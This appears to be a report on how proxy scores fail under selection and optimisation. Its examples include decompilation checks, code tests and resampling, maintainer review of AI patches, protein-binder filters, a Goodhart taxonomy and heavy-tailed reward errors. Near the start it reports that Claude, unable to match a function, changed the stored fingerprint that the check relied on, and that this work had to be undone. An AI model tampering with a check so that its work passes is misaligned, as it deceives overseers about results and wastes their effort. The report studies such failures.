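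The same kind of tool, a permuter, was useful when only an exact match counted. GambiConf's *Can LLMs Really Do Matching Decompilation?* reports a test on 60 functions from two other games, in which the system used the permuter's output only if it matched perfectly. The permuter helped match seven functions over three runs on one of the games, and the whole system matched 74% of functions on average.

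Lewis notes that source code can match the original exactly without explaining anything if it simply contains the original machine instructions. Once, when Claude could not match a function, it got around the check by changing the stored fingerprint of the original game that the check relied on. Lewis had to undo all the work that followed.

### Code that builds and passes but behaves differently

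Few games or pieces of malware come with tests, so some researchers check only whether recovered code compiles. This is a weak check, since only 21% to 23% of the programs that compiled in *Evaluating Neural Decompilation of Dart AOT Binaries* (Abualazm, Aboelhassan and Wassal, 2026) also passed their tests. CodeBLEU was not much better as a guide, with a rank correlation of 0.22 to 0.25 between a task's best score and its success on the tests.

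*CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (2026) compared five decompilers and used language models to repair their output. With the best decompiler, 65% to 74% of the repaired programs could be built, depending on the language model. No more than 22.3% reproduced any of the original program's behaviour, and 1.2% printed exactly the same output.

Code can also pass its tests and still behave differently from the original. Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026), in *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, generated new inputs by exploring how each original function behaves, then ran the original and the recovered code on them. Of 12,133 recovered functions that had passed every test in their benchmark, 4.9% behaved differently on at least one new input. For one system on one benchmark, the figure was 13%. These are lower bounds, since the new inputs cannot cover every case either.

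One function converts a position in a list into coordinates on a grid whose columns are six units wide, except the last, which is narrower. None of its ten tests reaches the last column. A system called SK2Decompile wrote a version that passed all ten but mishandled that column. For one position on a grid 16 wide and 8 high, it returned (8, −2) instead of (12, 6). This version was right on only 70 of 100 new inputs.

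Liu and colleagues also tested LLM4Decompile, a language model that rewrites the output of the traditional decompiler Ghidra, on 291 functions from real software libraries. The rewriting raised the share of functions that compile from 75% to 90%, but lowered the share that behaved like the original on every input from 74% to 62%. Ghidra leaves a visible placeholder where it cannot determine something, and this often stops the code from compiling. Language models tend to replace placeholders with plausible guesses, which may compile but be wrong.

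LLM4Decompile produced 183 compilable versions of functions with known vulnerabilities, but 25 of them no longer crashed on the input that exposes the flaw. An analyst who tested one of these 25 could wrongly conclude that the original was safe.

### Trying until the tests pass

Developers can easily run tests, so they can have a model write many programs and keep one that passes. Codex passed the tests on 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one try per problem, and produced at least one passing program for 70.2% with 100 tries. If every passing program were correct, a weak model with enough tries could match a strong one.

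Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested this idea in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used the original HumanEval and MBPP tests as the cutoff, then checked whether the accepted programs were correct using much larger sets of tests for the same problems. Each model generated at least 200 programs per problem on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

Weaker models had more false accepts. For some of them, the share of accepted programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy with a single try, so no number of tries would let them match it. In one typical false accept, a function meant to return the positive numbers in a list also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. False accepts also tended to be harder to read than correct programs. Much of the difference between models came from a subset of problems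 with poor tests.

The researchers then counted a correct program as a gain of 1, a false accept as a loss, and no passing program as 0. When the loss was four times the gain, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models tested, even if computing was free. When the loss was large enough, the best policy was not to try. The results varied between models, and for some the false-accept rate rose only slowly with more tries.

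Stroebl and colleagues attribute the rise in the rate to the difficulty of the remaining problems. The model solves easy problems within a few tries, so later tries go to hard ones, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. The tests are no more likely to accept a wrong program on the hundredth try than on the first.

### Why accuracy falls with more tries

To see how large this effect can be, suppose a model solves half of its tasks on 50% of tries and the other half on 0.1% of tries. Correct programs always pass the tests, and wrong ones pass 2% of the time. The model keeps trying each task until a program passes or it runs out of tries.

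*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives a formula for the chance that a task ends with a correct program after up to N tries:

chance of success = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here s is the chance that a single try passes, and a is the chance that it both passes and is correct. So a/s is the chance that a passing program is correct, and the second factor is the chance that at least one of N tries passes.

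Suppose that all working programs pass their tests, and that 2% of programs that don't work pass too. On an easy task where 50% of attempts work, the share that pass is 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.51, so 98% of the passing programs work. On a hard task where 0.1% of attempts work, the share that pass is 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.999 = 0.021, so only 4.8% of the passing programs work. The 98% and 4.8% don't depend on the number of attempts.

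| Tries allowed | Tasks with an accepted program | Hard tasks among these | Accepted programs that are correct | All tasks solved correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 4% | 94% | 25% |
| 10 | 60% | 16% | 83% | 49% |
| 100 | 94% | 47% | 54% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 50% | 51% | 51% |

With one try per task, nearly all accepted programs are for easy tasks. Well before 100 tries, almost every easy task has an accepted program. By 100 tries, 88% of the hard tasks have one too, but it is usually wrong. Accuracy among accepted programs falls from 94% to 54% only because more of them are for hard tasks.

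More tries never reduce the number of tasks solved correctly, so by that measure this is a shortfall rather than a reversal. Going from 10 tries to 100 raises the pass rate by 34 percentage points but the share of tasks solved correctly by less than 2. It becomes a reversal if false accepts carry a large enough penalty. With a penalty four times the gain from a correct program, the average result per task peaks at 0.28 with three tries, then falls to 0.09 with ten and −1.20 with 100.

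A program that needed many tries to pass its tests is less likely to be correct. In the example, a program that passes on the first try has a 94% chance of being correct, but one that first passes on the 20th has about a 5% chance. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found the same tendency in mathematics. When human experts rechecked answers that an automatic checker had accepted, the share of wrong answers rose with the number of attempts the problem had required. Language-model judges underestimated how often the checker was wrong.

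*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) describes the limit on accuracy with unlimited tries as the checker's precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. This works for a single task but can mislead on a mixture of tasks. In the example, measuring precision from one try per task would give 94%, while the true limit is 51%.

Checking the same program again may not help either, because rerunning a fixed set of tests gives the same result. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* shows that taking the majority verdict from several runs of a less predictable judge raises the limit only if it makes false acceptances rarer relative to correct ones.

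False accepts can also have a small benefit, but only when problems share a limited number of tries, which was not the case in the example above. In simulations in *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), a system that kept working on each problem until an answer passed sometimes solved more problems correctly with an imperfect checker than with a perfect one, because false accepts stopped it from spending more tries on hard problems.

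### What project maintainers would accept

A code change can pass more thorough tests and still be unfit for a real project. People who maintain open-source software also care whether the change is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves other features working.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers to review 296 code changes written by AI models ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes were attempts to solve problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects with automatic tests. The maintainers worked on three of those projects and did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

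Maintainers can disagree about good code, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so METR divided the models' approval rates by 0.68. A model with 34% approval, for example, would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the models' changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with tests.

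Some of the rejected changes did not solve the problem or broke other code, so they were false accepts even in the narrow sense of the worked example. Others worked but were badly written. Better tests of behaviour would catch more of the changes that did not work, but few of those that were only badly written.

METR also found that the maintainers' scores had risen about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. This is weak evidence, because the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level and shrank to 4 points, with a large margin of error, when METR counted only models that were the best available at release.

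Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that tests written for one change may reject other valid solutions. This does not seem to have affected METR's result much. In a check of 27 problems, the tests wrongly rejected a valid change for only one.

The models had a single attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR expects that better instructions could fix many of the quality problems, and newer models may do better anyway. But retrying until the tests pass, unlike revising after a review, would probably increase the number of wrong solutions to hard problems that pass, as in the worked example, and so the share of passing changes that maintainers reject.

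## Protein designs that pass the computer filter and designs that bind

A laboratory has to make and test a newly designed protein to find out what it does. Designers therefore generate thousands of candidates on a computer, discard most of them using cutoffs on similarity scores, and test the rest. Some methods also optimise the candidates for the same scores before applying the cutoffs.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. Their order, called the sequence, helps determine the three-dimensional shape the chain folds into, and the shape influences what the protein does. A binder is a protein that attaches to another protein. Some cancers use a protein called PD-L1 to evade the immune system, and a binder that covers the right part of PD-L1 could block it. Biologists call PD-L1 the target, but here it is called the "target protein" because "target" refers to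 what the scores are meant to measure, which is whether the design binds.

### How a structure predictor checks a design

According to the review *Protein engineering* (2026), designers generally choose a spot on the target protein, design a backbone (the path of the chain) that fits against it, and look for a sequence likely to fold into that backbone. They then predict the protein's shape from its sequence, using a tool such as the neural network AlphaFold2, and compare the predicted shape with the intended one.

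The usual measure of the difference is the root-mean-square deviation, or RMSD. A program lays one shape over the other as closely as possible and measures the distance d between the two positions of each atom it compares:

RMSD = √((d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n)

RMSD is measured in angstroms (Å), each a ten-billionth of a metre, and designers often accept an RMSD under 2 Å. Because RMSD is an average, it can hide a local error. Suppose 90 of 100 atoms are off by 0.5 Å and the other ten, which form a loop, are off by 6 Å. The RMSD is √((90 × 0.25 + 10 × 36) / 100), or 1.96 Å, so the design passes. If that loop is the part that should touch the target protein, the design may well not bind.

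Predictors also give confidence scores, which estimate how accurate their predictions are. The table lists the most common ones, with cutoffs from two papers. *AlphaDesign* (2025) describes a design method, and *ProtDBench* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compares predictors and design methods.

| Score | Meaning | Cutoffs in use |
|---|---|---|
| RMSD | Distance between the intended and predicted shapes | Under 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5 Å |
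| pLDDT | Expected accuracy of the prediction around each amino acid, from 0 to 100 | Over 70, 80 or 90 |
| ipTM | Expected accuracy of the way the two proteins fit together, from 0 to 1 | Over 0.5 or 0.85 |
| Interface error (ipAE) | Expected error in the position of one protein relative to the other | Under 7, 10 or 10.85 Å |

Only RMSD compares the design with a reference. The other three scores are more like the predicted listener ratings for speech. None of the four scores measures binding.

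The share of designs that pass depends heavily on the cutoff. In *AlphaDesign*, 39.1% of the 50-amino-acid binders met what the paper treats as the standard rule, an RMSD under 2 Å and a pLDDT over 70. Only 6% of the same binders had an RMSD under 1 Å and an interface error under 10 Å.

### Sequences optimised against AlphaFold

Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022), in *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, used a predictor's confidence to guide the design itself. They wanted proteins whose copies join into symmetrical rings, but did not specify a shape in advance. A program started from a random sequence and changed it step by step, using AlphaFold2 to predict the structure each time. It searched for symmetrical structures with a high pLDDT and a high pTM, which estimates the accuracy of the overall predicted shape. Successful searches typically took a few hundred steps.

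The researchers picked 150 designs with a pLDDT above 70 and a pTM above 0.7 and produced them in *E. coli*. Almost none yielded a significant amount of dissolved protein, and the median yield was 9 milligrams per litre of culture. A few dissolved slightly, but none of these passed both basic checks on their structure.

Wicky and colleagues then kept the shapes and replaced the sequences using ProteinMPNN. *Robust deep learning based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN* (Dauparas, Anishchenko and colleagues, 2022) describes this neural network, which was trained on known protein structures to predict which amino acid belongs at each position of a backbone. Wicky and colleagues generated 24 to 48 new sequences for each shape and used AlphaFold2 to check that they should still form the intended assembly.

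This time the bacteria produced large amounts of 71 of the 96 proteins tested, with a median yield of 247 milligrams per litre. At least 21 had the right number of copies in the most precise test. Crystal structures of seven designs typically differed from the intended shapes by only 0.6 Å. The search against AlphaFold2 had therefore found shapes that real proteins can take, but had given them sequences that did not work.

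### Why the second model helped

Both sets of sequences scored well with AlphaFold2, so its scores could not distinguish them. Wicky and colleagues suspect that the optimisation had produced adversarial sequences, which the predictor scores with high confidence but which lack the physical properties of a real protein. ProteinMPNN chose its sequences from the backbone alone, so it was not selecting for whatever had inflated AlphaFold2's confidence. The later AlphaFold2 check also applied much less optimisation pressure, because it involved a few dozen sequences per shape rather than hundreds of successive changes.

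ProteinMPNN had also learned from proteins that laboratories had managed to produce and study, which probably steered it towards sequences that fold and dissolve.

Results from a held-out predictor support this explanation. RF2, a version of the rival program RoseTTAFold, could not confidently predict the structure of most of the original sequences, but it successfully predicted almost all of the redesigned ones. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, since the redesigned proteins had to meet a slightly stricter pLDDT cutoff, but that difference is unlikely to explain a 27-fold rise in yield.

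A low AlphaFold2 score does not prove that a sequence will fail, either. Dauparas and colleagues used ProteinMPNN to write new sequences for 396 natural protein structures. Given one sequence at a time, AlphaFold2 predicted the natural shapes more confidently and accurately from the new sequences than from the natural ones, even though the natural sequences do fold into those shapes. The score therefore depends partly on how easily AlphaFold2 can infer a structure from a sequence.

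Designs from separate shape and sequence models can still have weaknesses that the usual scores don't detect. *Sequence and structural determinants of efficacious de novo chimaeric antigen receptors* (2026) compared binders from two methods, RFdiffusion and BindCraft. RFdiffusion generates backbones, and a separate model then designs their sequences. The RFdiffusion binders contained more alanine, a small amino acid that forms few contacts with other proteins. The paper suggests that the extra alanine limited binding even though the designs passed the recommended cutoffs. Filtering with Protenix, a newer structure predictor, might remove some of these designs, since Liu and colleagues found that it sometimes predicts disordered structures for sequences with too much alanine.

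### From folding to binding

In *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning* (2023), Bennett, Coventry and colleagues distinguish two ways a binder can fail. The sequence may not fold into the intended shape, or it may fold correctly but not attach to the target protein.

Bennett and colleagues first reanalysed about a million designs for ten target proteins that a laboratory had already tested. The designers had made them with Rosetta, an older program that estimates the energy of a structure from physics, and had not filtered them with AlphaFold. Very few of the designs bound their targets. In the subset that Liu and colleagues used, about 1% of designs bound the target protein FGFR2, but only 0.015% bound EGFR. Bennett and colleagues found that interface error separated binders from other designs best, and that success rose sharply when it was below 10 Å.

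They then tested this cutoff on four new target proteins. For each, a laboratory tested about 15,000 designs selected with physics-based scores and about 5,000 for which AlphaFold2 predicted an interface error under 10 Å. A design counted as a success if it bound at a concentration below 4 micromolar.

The AlphaFold2 filter raised the success rate 8-fold for one target protein and 30-fold for a site on another. For the other two target proteins, only the AlphaFold2 filter yielded any binders. Neither filter yielded any for a second site on one of the four proteins.

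The cutoff was clearly informative, but more than 99% of the designs that passed it did not bind. With a base rate of 0.015%, even a 30-fold improvement raises the success rate to only 0.45%.

### Ranking thousands of tested designs

Newer design methods produce binders much more often, which makes it easier to compare scores. *Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design* (2025), a meta-analysis of 3,766 tested designs for 15 target proteins, calculated more than 200 features of each design. The best predictor of binding was ipSAE, a score for the interface between the two proteins, calculated from AlphaFold3's estimates of the error in its own prediction. Its average precision was 1.4 times that of interface error. Adding physical measures, such as how well the two surfaces fit together, improved the predictions further.

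Average precision measures how near the top of a ranking the binders are. For each binder, the calculation takes the designs from the top of the list down to that binder and finds the share that bind. It then averages these shares. If the first and third of four designs bind, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2, or 0.83. If the second and fourth bind, it is 0.5.

*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026, for Anthropic) tested newer predictors on 3,532 designs from the same dataset, of which 391 (11%) bound. Average precision within each target protein was 0.55 for AlphaFold3, 0.62 for the best single new predictor and 0.66 for three new predictors combined. The combination's advantage over AlphaFold3 was 0.11 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.26).

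Shanehsazzadeh then had two Claude models design binders and score the candidates with these three predictors. Claude chose 30 designs for each target protein and ranked them largely by these scores. Two laboratories tested all of them. In the main runs, 49% of the designs ranked first bound, compared with 44% of the top five, 39% of the top ten and 28% of all 30. The ranking therefore helped identify binders even among designs that had already passed a filter.

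The scores were much worse at predicting which target proteins would be hard to bind. Of 90 designs for each target, 72 bound TREM2 and 54 bound VEGF-A, but only three bound an artificial protein called BBF-14 and none bound MBP, a bacterial protein. Yet the median ipSAE-based score was 0.72 for VEGF-A and between 0.68 and 0.70 for BBF-14 and MBP, a difference too small to have predicted these failures. Among the designs that bound, a higher score was only weakly associated with tighter binding (rank correlation 0.16).

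Different predictors also give high scores to largely different sets of binders. Liu and colleagues took the 1% of the older Rosetta designs with the highest ipTM from each of several predictors, and few true binders were in the top 1% for many predictors. Requiring a high score from several predictors would therefore discard many good designs.

### When the generator and the filter share a predictor

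A filter cannot detect an error that it shares with the generator. The earlier example of keeping the best of 100 outputs, with a correlation of 0.8 between score and target, shows why. If a predictor's score is a design's true quality plus an independent error, the winning design has an expected score of 3.1 standard deviations of true quality, of which 2.0 is real quality and 1.1 is error.

The next table shows what happens if a filter then scores this winner. The predictors are equally accurate on designs that nobody has selected.

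| Predictor used as the filter | Winner's expected quality | Winner's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| The one used for selection | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| A related one, whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first one's | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| An unrelated one | 2.0 | 2.0 |

With a cutoff of 2.5, the typical winner passes the first filter easily and the second narrowly, but fails the third. The effect can be larger when a program optimises a sequence over hundreds of steps, because it can exploit systematic errors as well as chance ones. Liu and colleagues warn that a filter from the same family as the generator's predictor may therefore overstate success rates, even if the two are not identical.

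BindCraft, a popular design program, has this overlap. *Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design* explains that BindCraft optimises binders against the multi-protein version of AlphaFold2. A variant of ProteinMPNN redesigns the parts of the binder that do not touch the target protein, and the single-protein version of AlphaFold2 and a physics program then filter the results.

BindCraft still works well in the laboratory. Pacesa, Nickel, Schellhaas and colleagues (2025) report in *One-shot Design of Functional Protein Binders with Bindcraft* that between 10% and 100% of designs bound, depending on the experiment. Optimisation against AlphaFold2 therefore doesn't have to fail as it did in 2022. The partial redesign probably helps, and so may BindCraft's default use of five AlphaFold2 models instead of one. However, *Evaluating BindCraft for Generative Design of High-Affinity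 Peptides* (2025) found no detectable binding for the short chains BindCraft designed for PD-1 and PD-L1.

The overlap mainly makes it hard to compare methods by computer alone. Liu and colleagues ran seven generators and filtered the results with AlphaFold2, using cutoffs that BindCraft's developers had proposed. For the target protein EGFR, 9.9% of BindCraft's sequences passed, compared with less than 0.2% for each of the five generators that do not optimise against a predictor. BindCraft's binders may be better, or the filter may favour them. For another target, VirB8, 16% of BindCraft's sequences passed, compared with 46% for the generator PXDesign, so sharing a predictor with the filter does not guarantee the highest pass rate.

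Using the same predictor to select designs and to evaluate them can also make it look worse than it is. Shanehsazzadeh found that the three predictors Claude had used for filtering had an average precision of 0.52 on the lab-tested designs, while seven other predictors combined reached 0.57. Range restriction probably explains part of this difference, because all the tested designs had high scores from the first three. A fair test of a filter needs designs that it did not help to select, such as the old Rosetta designs.

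A better predictor can reveal errors in designs that an earlier filter accepted. *Atomically accurate de novo design of antibodies with RFdiffusion* describes a design that bound the intended part of a coronavirus protein but in the wrong orientation. AlphaFold3, which came out after the design work, predicted the real orientation, so a filter using it would have rejected the design.

### Laboratory success rates

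In November 2026, OpenAI showed that a general language model can design binders too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 designed the shapes using reasoning and code, while specialised models helped supply the sequences and choose which candidates to test. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that 35 of the 322 proteins tested (10.9%) bound: 18 to IL-17A, eight to VEGF-A, five to PD-L1, three to IL-7Rα and one to TrkA.

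This rate is lower than many others. AlphaProteo, a design system from Google DeepMind, produced binders for seven of eight target proteins, with success rates between 9% and 88%. The original study of RFdiffusion also reported higher rates than OpenAI's, but OpenAI points out that such rates depend on how strictly researchers filter designs before testing and on what they count as binding.

Binding rates also depend on the target protein and the task. In a second experiment, OpenAI's model wrote new sequences for binder shapes that researchers already knew. Of these, 75 of 88 bound the target protein MDM2, but only 8 of 59 bound PD-1. For three new shapes, 14 of 107 proteins bound. We therefore can't tell from the overall rate of 10.9% whether GPT-6.2 designs better or worse shapes than AlphaProteo or BindCraft.

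A fairer comparison comes from Adaptyv Bio, a company that tests proteins and runs open design competitions. It measured Claude's designs with the same method it had used for competition entries aimed at the same target proteins. The next table counts only binders that Adaptyv Bio confirmed, and leaves out a sixth target protein because the test of Claude's designs for it had no controls.

| Target protein | Claude's designs that bound | Competition entries that bound |
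|---|---|---|
| TREM2 | 65 of 90 (72%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |
| RBX1 | 23 of 90 (26%) | 9 of 245 (4%) |
| Nipah virus G | 19 of 90 (21%) | 69 of 666 (10%) |
| EGFR | 10 of 90 (11%) | 20 of 284 (7%) |
| 15-PGDH | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 106 (1%) |

Claude's lead is statistically significant for the first three. But Claude had access to reports or results from four of these competitions while it worked, and the competing teams had different budgets, so the differences in the table can't be attributed to the method alone.

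*Validation and analysis of 12,000 AI-driven CAR-T designs* (2026) describes another competition, *Bits to Binders*, in which teams submitted 12,000 designs meant to bind a protein called CD20. The organisers counted a design as a success if it made immune cells multiply in response to CD20, which requires more than binding. By this measure, 707 designs succeeded. The teams' success rates ranged from 0.6% to 38.4%, even though they all had the same target protein and test.

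Laboratories can also disagree about the same design. Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience measured the same 1,235 of Claude's designs using different methods, and their initial results agreed for 89% of them. Shanehsazzadeh combined the two sets of measurements under a fixed rule, which gave 354 binders among 1,320 designs, compared with 336 by Adaptyv Bio's classification alone.

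## What the cases share and where they differ

In all eight cases, a score that was a useful guide to ordinary outputs became a worse guide to selected or optimised ones, but for different reasons. A face search returns an innocent stranger because a gallery of millions nearly always contains someone who looks similar, and raising the cutoff removes most of these strangers. A speech network adds a very loud click to a recording because an error in the scoring program gives recordings with the click a higher score, and training harder on the score makes the click more likely.

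### Four ways a score and its target come apart

Manheim and Garrabrant use "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimisation causes the statistical relation between a goal and its measure to collapse. They distinguish four types.

A regressional effect occurs because selecting for an inexact score also selects for its errors. In the simplest model, the score is the target plus normally distributed noise, as in the example of keeping the best of 100 outputs. Every inexact score has this effect.

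An extremal effect occurs when selection reaches outputs unlike those on which anyone established the relation. The known relation may have been only an approximation, or the true relation may change at some point a:

target = score + x, if the score is at most a

target = score + y, if the score is above a

If y is far below x, outputs just above a are worse than those just below it. *Embedded Agency*, a 2019 paper on agents that are part of the world they act on, compares the difference between regressional and extremal effects to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Extremal effects are harder to anticipate because they involve a sharp change.

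A causal effect requires someone to intervene in the system, not just select from what it produces. They may set the score directly, as a teacher does by altering grades, or change either something that links the target to the score or a shared cause of both. If a teacher trains general test-taking skills, marks on two tests may both rise while the correlation between them falls.

An adversarial effect involves another person or system with different goals. In a well-known story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

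The types overlap. "Adversarial" describes who causes the effect, while the other three describe how it happens. In a reply to the LessWrong critique *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, Manheim argues that every failure involving several agents is also a single-agent failure, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

Selecting and intervening are also hard to separate in machine learning, because reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more common and then selects again from the new outputs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives an example in which informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model learns to reward length and selection produces longer answers that are no better. The paper calls this effect causal but expects it to look much like a regressional one. Manheim and Garrabrant would not call it causal if the developer only selected among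 existing answers.

The critique also questions whether regressional effects belong on the list. If taller people are better at basketball on average at every height, height is as good a guide among very tall people as among others, so the relationship hasn't collapsed. This is a fair objection to the name, and it fits the normal example, where the same formula links score and target at every score. But a developer who expects the winning output to be as good as its score will still overestimate its quality.

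Some problems do not fit any of the four types. Edit similarity was a poor score even before anyone had optimised anything, since it ranked three versions of a short Python function in exactly the wrong order. The types also barely account for base rates. A cutoff can accept mostly bad candidates because good ones are rare, even if the relation between score and target is the same everywhere.

### The eight cases side by side

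In this table, "access" means what the person or program producing the outputs can learn about how those outputs score. The researchers seldom classified their own results, so the types are a matter of judgement.

| Case | Strongest pressure | Access to the score | Main types | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech enhancement | Thousands of training steps or direct changes to the recording | Full, including gradients | Causal, extremal | Reversal with some single scores |
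| Machine translation | Reranking and reinforcement learning | The same or related metrics | Extremal, adversarial | Mostly shortfall |
| Image generation | Training on FID | Full, including gradients | Causal, extremal | Shortfall, with reversal under extreme training |
| Text rewards | Best of up to 60,000 answers, or reinforcement learning | Scores or verdicts | Regressional, then extremal | Shortfall, then reversal |
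| Face search | Comparison with millions of pictures | None | Regressional | Shortfall |
| Text-overlap filters | Repeated rewording | Pass or fail | Regressional, adversarial | Shortfall |
| Program code | Hundreds of tries | Pass or fail | Regressional | Shortfall, or reversal if false accepts are costly |
| Protein design | Hundreds of changes to a sequence, then a cutoff | Scores at each step | Extremal, regressional | Shortfall with filters; near-total failure of sequences optimised against one predictor |

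The clearest reversals occurred where a system could repeatedly produce new outputs and see their scores. In face search, nobody adjusts the photographs to raise the score, and a stricter cutoff makes the matches more reliable. But systems with more access to the scores also tend to be under more pressure to raise them, so these cases can't be used to separate the two effects.

There are exceptions in both directions. One training run still collapsed into nearly empty answers when language-model judges answered only yes or no, because the model being trained had thousands of attempts. Image generators trained with full gradients produced pictures that people preferred to the originals, at least when the training distance was computed with several networks.

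A competition can add adversarial pressure without any cheating, as when translation teams knew roughly which metrics the organisers would use and trained on similar ones. Other cases are hard to classify. When Claude changed the stored fingerprint of a video game to pass a check, it set the measure directly, which is a causal effect. Whether it was also adversarial depends on whether one thinks Claude had a different goal from the developer's.

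Base rates matter most in the four cases that rely on cutoffs. Binders were so rare among the older protein designs that most designs passing even an informative filter failed to bind, and for code the base rate falls as a model makes more attempts. In the cases that rely on optimisation, the result depends largely on how common outputs that exploit loopholes are, compared with outputs that score equally well because they are good.

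### One loophole in a thousand outputs

Suppose the target follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score equals the target for 999 outputs in 1,000. The remaining output has a loophole that adds 10 to its score without changing its target value. Loopholes are equally common in good and bad outputs.

If none of the n outputs has a loophole, the best one wins. If one does, it wins, and its expected target value is 0 because it won only through the extra 10 points. If several do, the best of those wins. For n = 100, the chance of no loophole is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. The expected maximum of 100 ordinary outputs is 2.5, so the winner's expected target value is about 0.9 × 2.5, or 2.3.

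| n | Chance of at least one loophole | Winner's expected target |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 1.5 |

The highest-scoring output from a set of 1,000 is worse on average than the highest-scoring output from a set of 10. The score does not reflect this decline, because its expected maximum keeps rising with the number of outputs.

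The same happens with a cutoff. As the cutoff rises from 2 to 3 to 4, the share of accepted outputs with the loophole rises from about 4% to 43% to 97%, and the average target value of accepted outputs falls from 2.3 to 1.9 to 0.1. The cutoff removes nearly all the outputs without the loophole but keeps every output with it except the very worst.

A meta-evaluation would probably miss the problem. The correlation between score and target over all outputs is 0.95, above the 0.8 in the normal example. A test on 100 outputs has a 90% chance of including no loophole, in which case the measured correlation would be perfect.

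In best-of-n selection, a shortfall can become a reversal, with the target falling as n grows, only if outputs with higher scores are worse on average over some range of scores. In this example, an output that scores 5 almost certainly has a target of 5, while one that scores 7 almost certainly has the loophole and a target of −3. The loophole becomes the more likely explanation for a score at about 5.7. There must also be enough optimisation pressure to reach that range, which here means that n must be large enough for a loophole to be likely among the candidates.

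Training can make a similarity score drift sooner from what it is meant to measure, because reinforcement learning makes outputs that exploit a rewarded loophole more common, and a program that uses gradients may be able to construct such outputs directly.

In the last row of the table, the target is rising again because about ten of the 10,000 outputs have the loophole, and the program picks the best of those. The program would need over 50,000 outputs to get back to the quality of the best of 100. El-Mhamdi and Hoang saw a similar rise, fall and second rise in numerical calculations with log-normally distributed errors, though they caution that the calculations may be unreliable.

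### The optimiser's curse

In decision analysis, a company might estimate the value of several projects and choose the one with the highest estimate. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) show that the chosen project will, on average, be worth less than its estimate, even if each project's estimate is right on average.

The chosen project's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the project that is really best. On average, the best project's estimate equals its true value, which is at least as high as the chosen project's true value. So the chosen project's expected estimate is at least as high as its expected true value, and strictly higher if errors can change which project comes out on top. The proof assumes only that the estimates are unbiased, so the errors need not be normal or independent.

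The size of the disappointment depends on the options. Suppose there are three and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. If all three have the same true value, the expected disappointment is 0.85. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper shows how it shrinks as the true values move apart:

| Gap between true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
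|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original paper gave 0.22 for a gap of 1, less than half the correct figure. The disappointment grows with the number of options. Luke Muehlhauser (2011) estimates it at about 2 for 30 equally good options in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

Developers seldom know that a similarity score is unbiased for each output, and many scores are not in the same units as the target. The theorem applies most directly to scores that predict a human rating, such as DNSMOS for speech or COMET for translations. The metric used to select translations overestimated their quality, as expected from the theorem, but so did other neural metrics, which the theorem doesn't cover.

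Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which combines each estimate with prior knowledge of the options. In the normal example, the target accounts for 0.64 of the score's variance, so the correction multiplies the winner's score of 3.1, in the target's units, by 0.64. This gives the right expectation of 2.0. If all estimates are equally reliable, the correction leaves their order unchanged, so it improves the forecast without changing which option is chosen.

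*Embedded Agency* describes regressional effects as seemingly the easiest to beat for this reason. But the correction is only as accurate as its model of the errors. If a developer knew about the loophole in the previous example, the correction would mark down every output scoring above 5.7, and the best of 1,000 outputs would have an expected target value of about 3.2 instead of 1.4. A developer who didn't know about the loophole would take a score of 10 to mean that the output was exceptionally good.

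### Errors with heavy tails

An error has a heavy tail if the chance of it exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x, as 1/x³ does. A normal distribution has a light tail.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study language models trained on a score with heavy-tailed errors. Developers usually limit a model's KL distance from the original model to keep it from exploiting such errors. The researchers prove that if the score is heavy-tailed, there are always models with an arbitrarily high average score and a KL distance arbitrarily close to zero.

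To see why, suppose the chance that an output scores above x is 1/x³ for any x of at least 1, which gives an average score of 1.5. One output in a million scores above 100, and these outputs average 150. If training makes them 10,000 times as common, or one output in 100, the overall average doubles to about 3. The KL is only about 0.08, because the other outputs are almost as likely as before.

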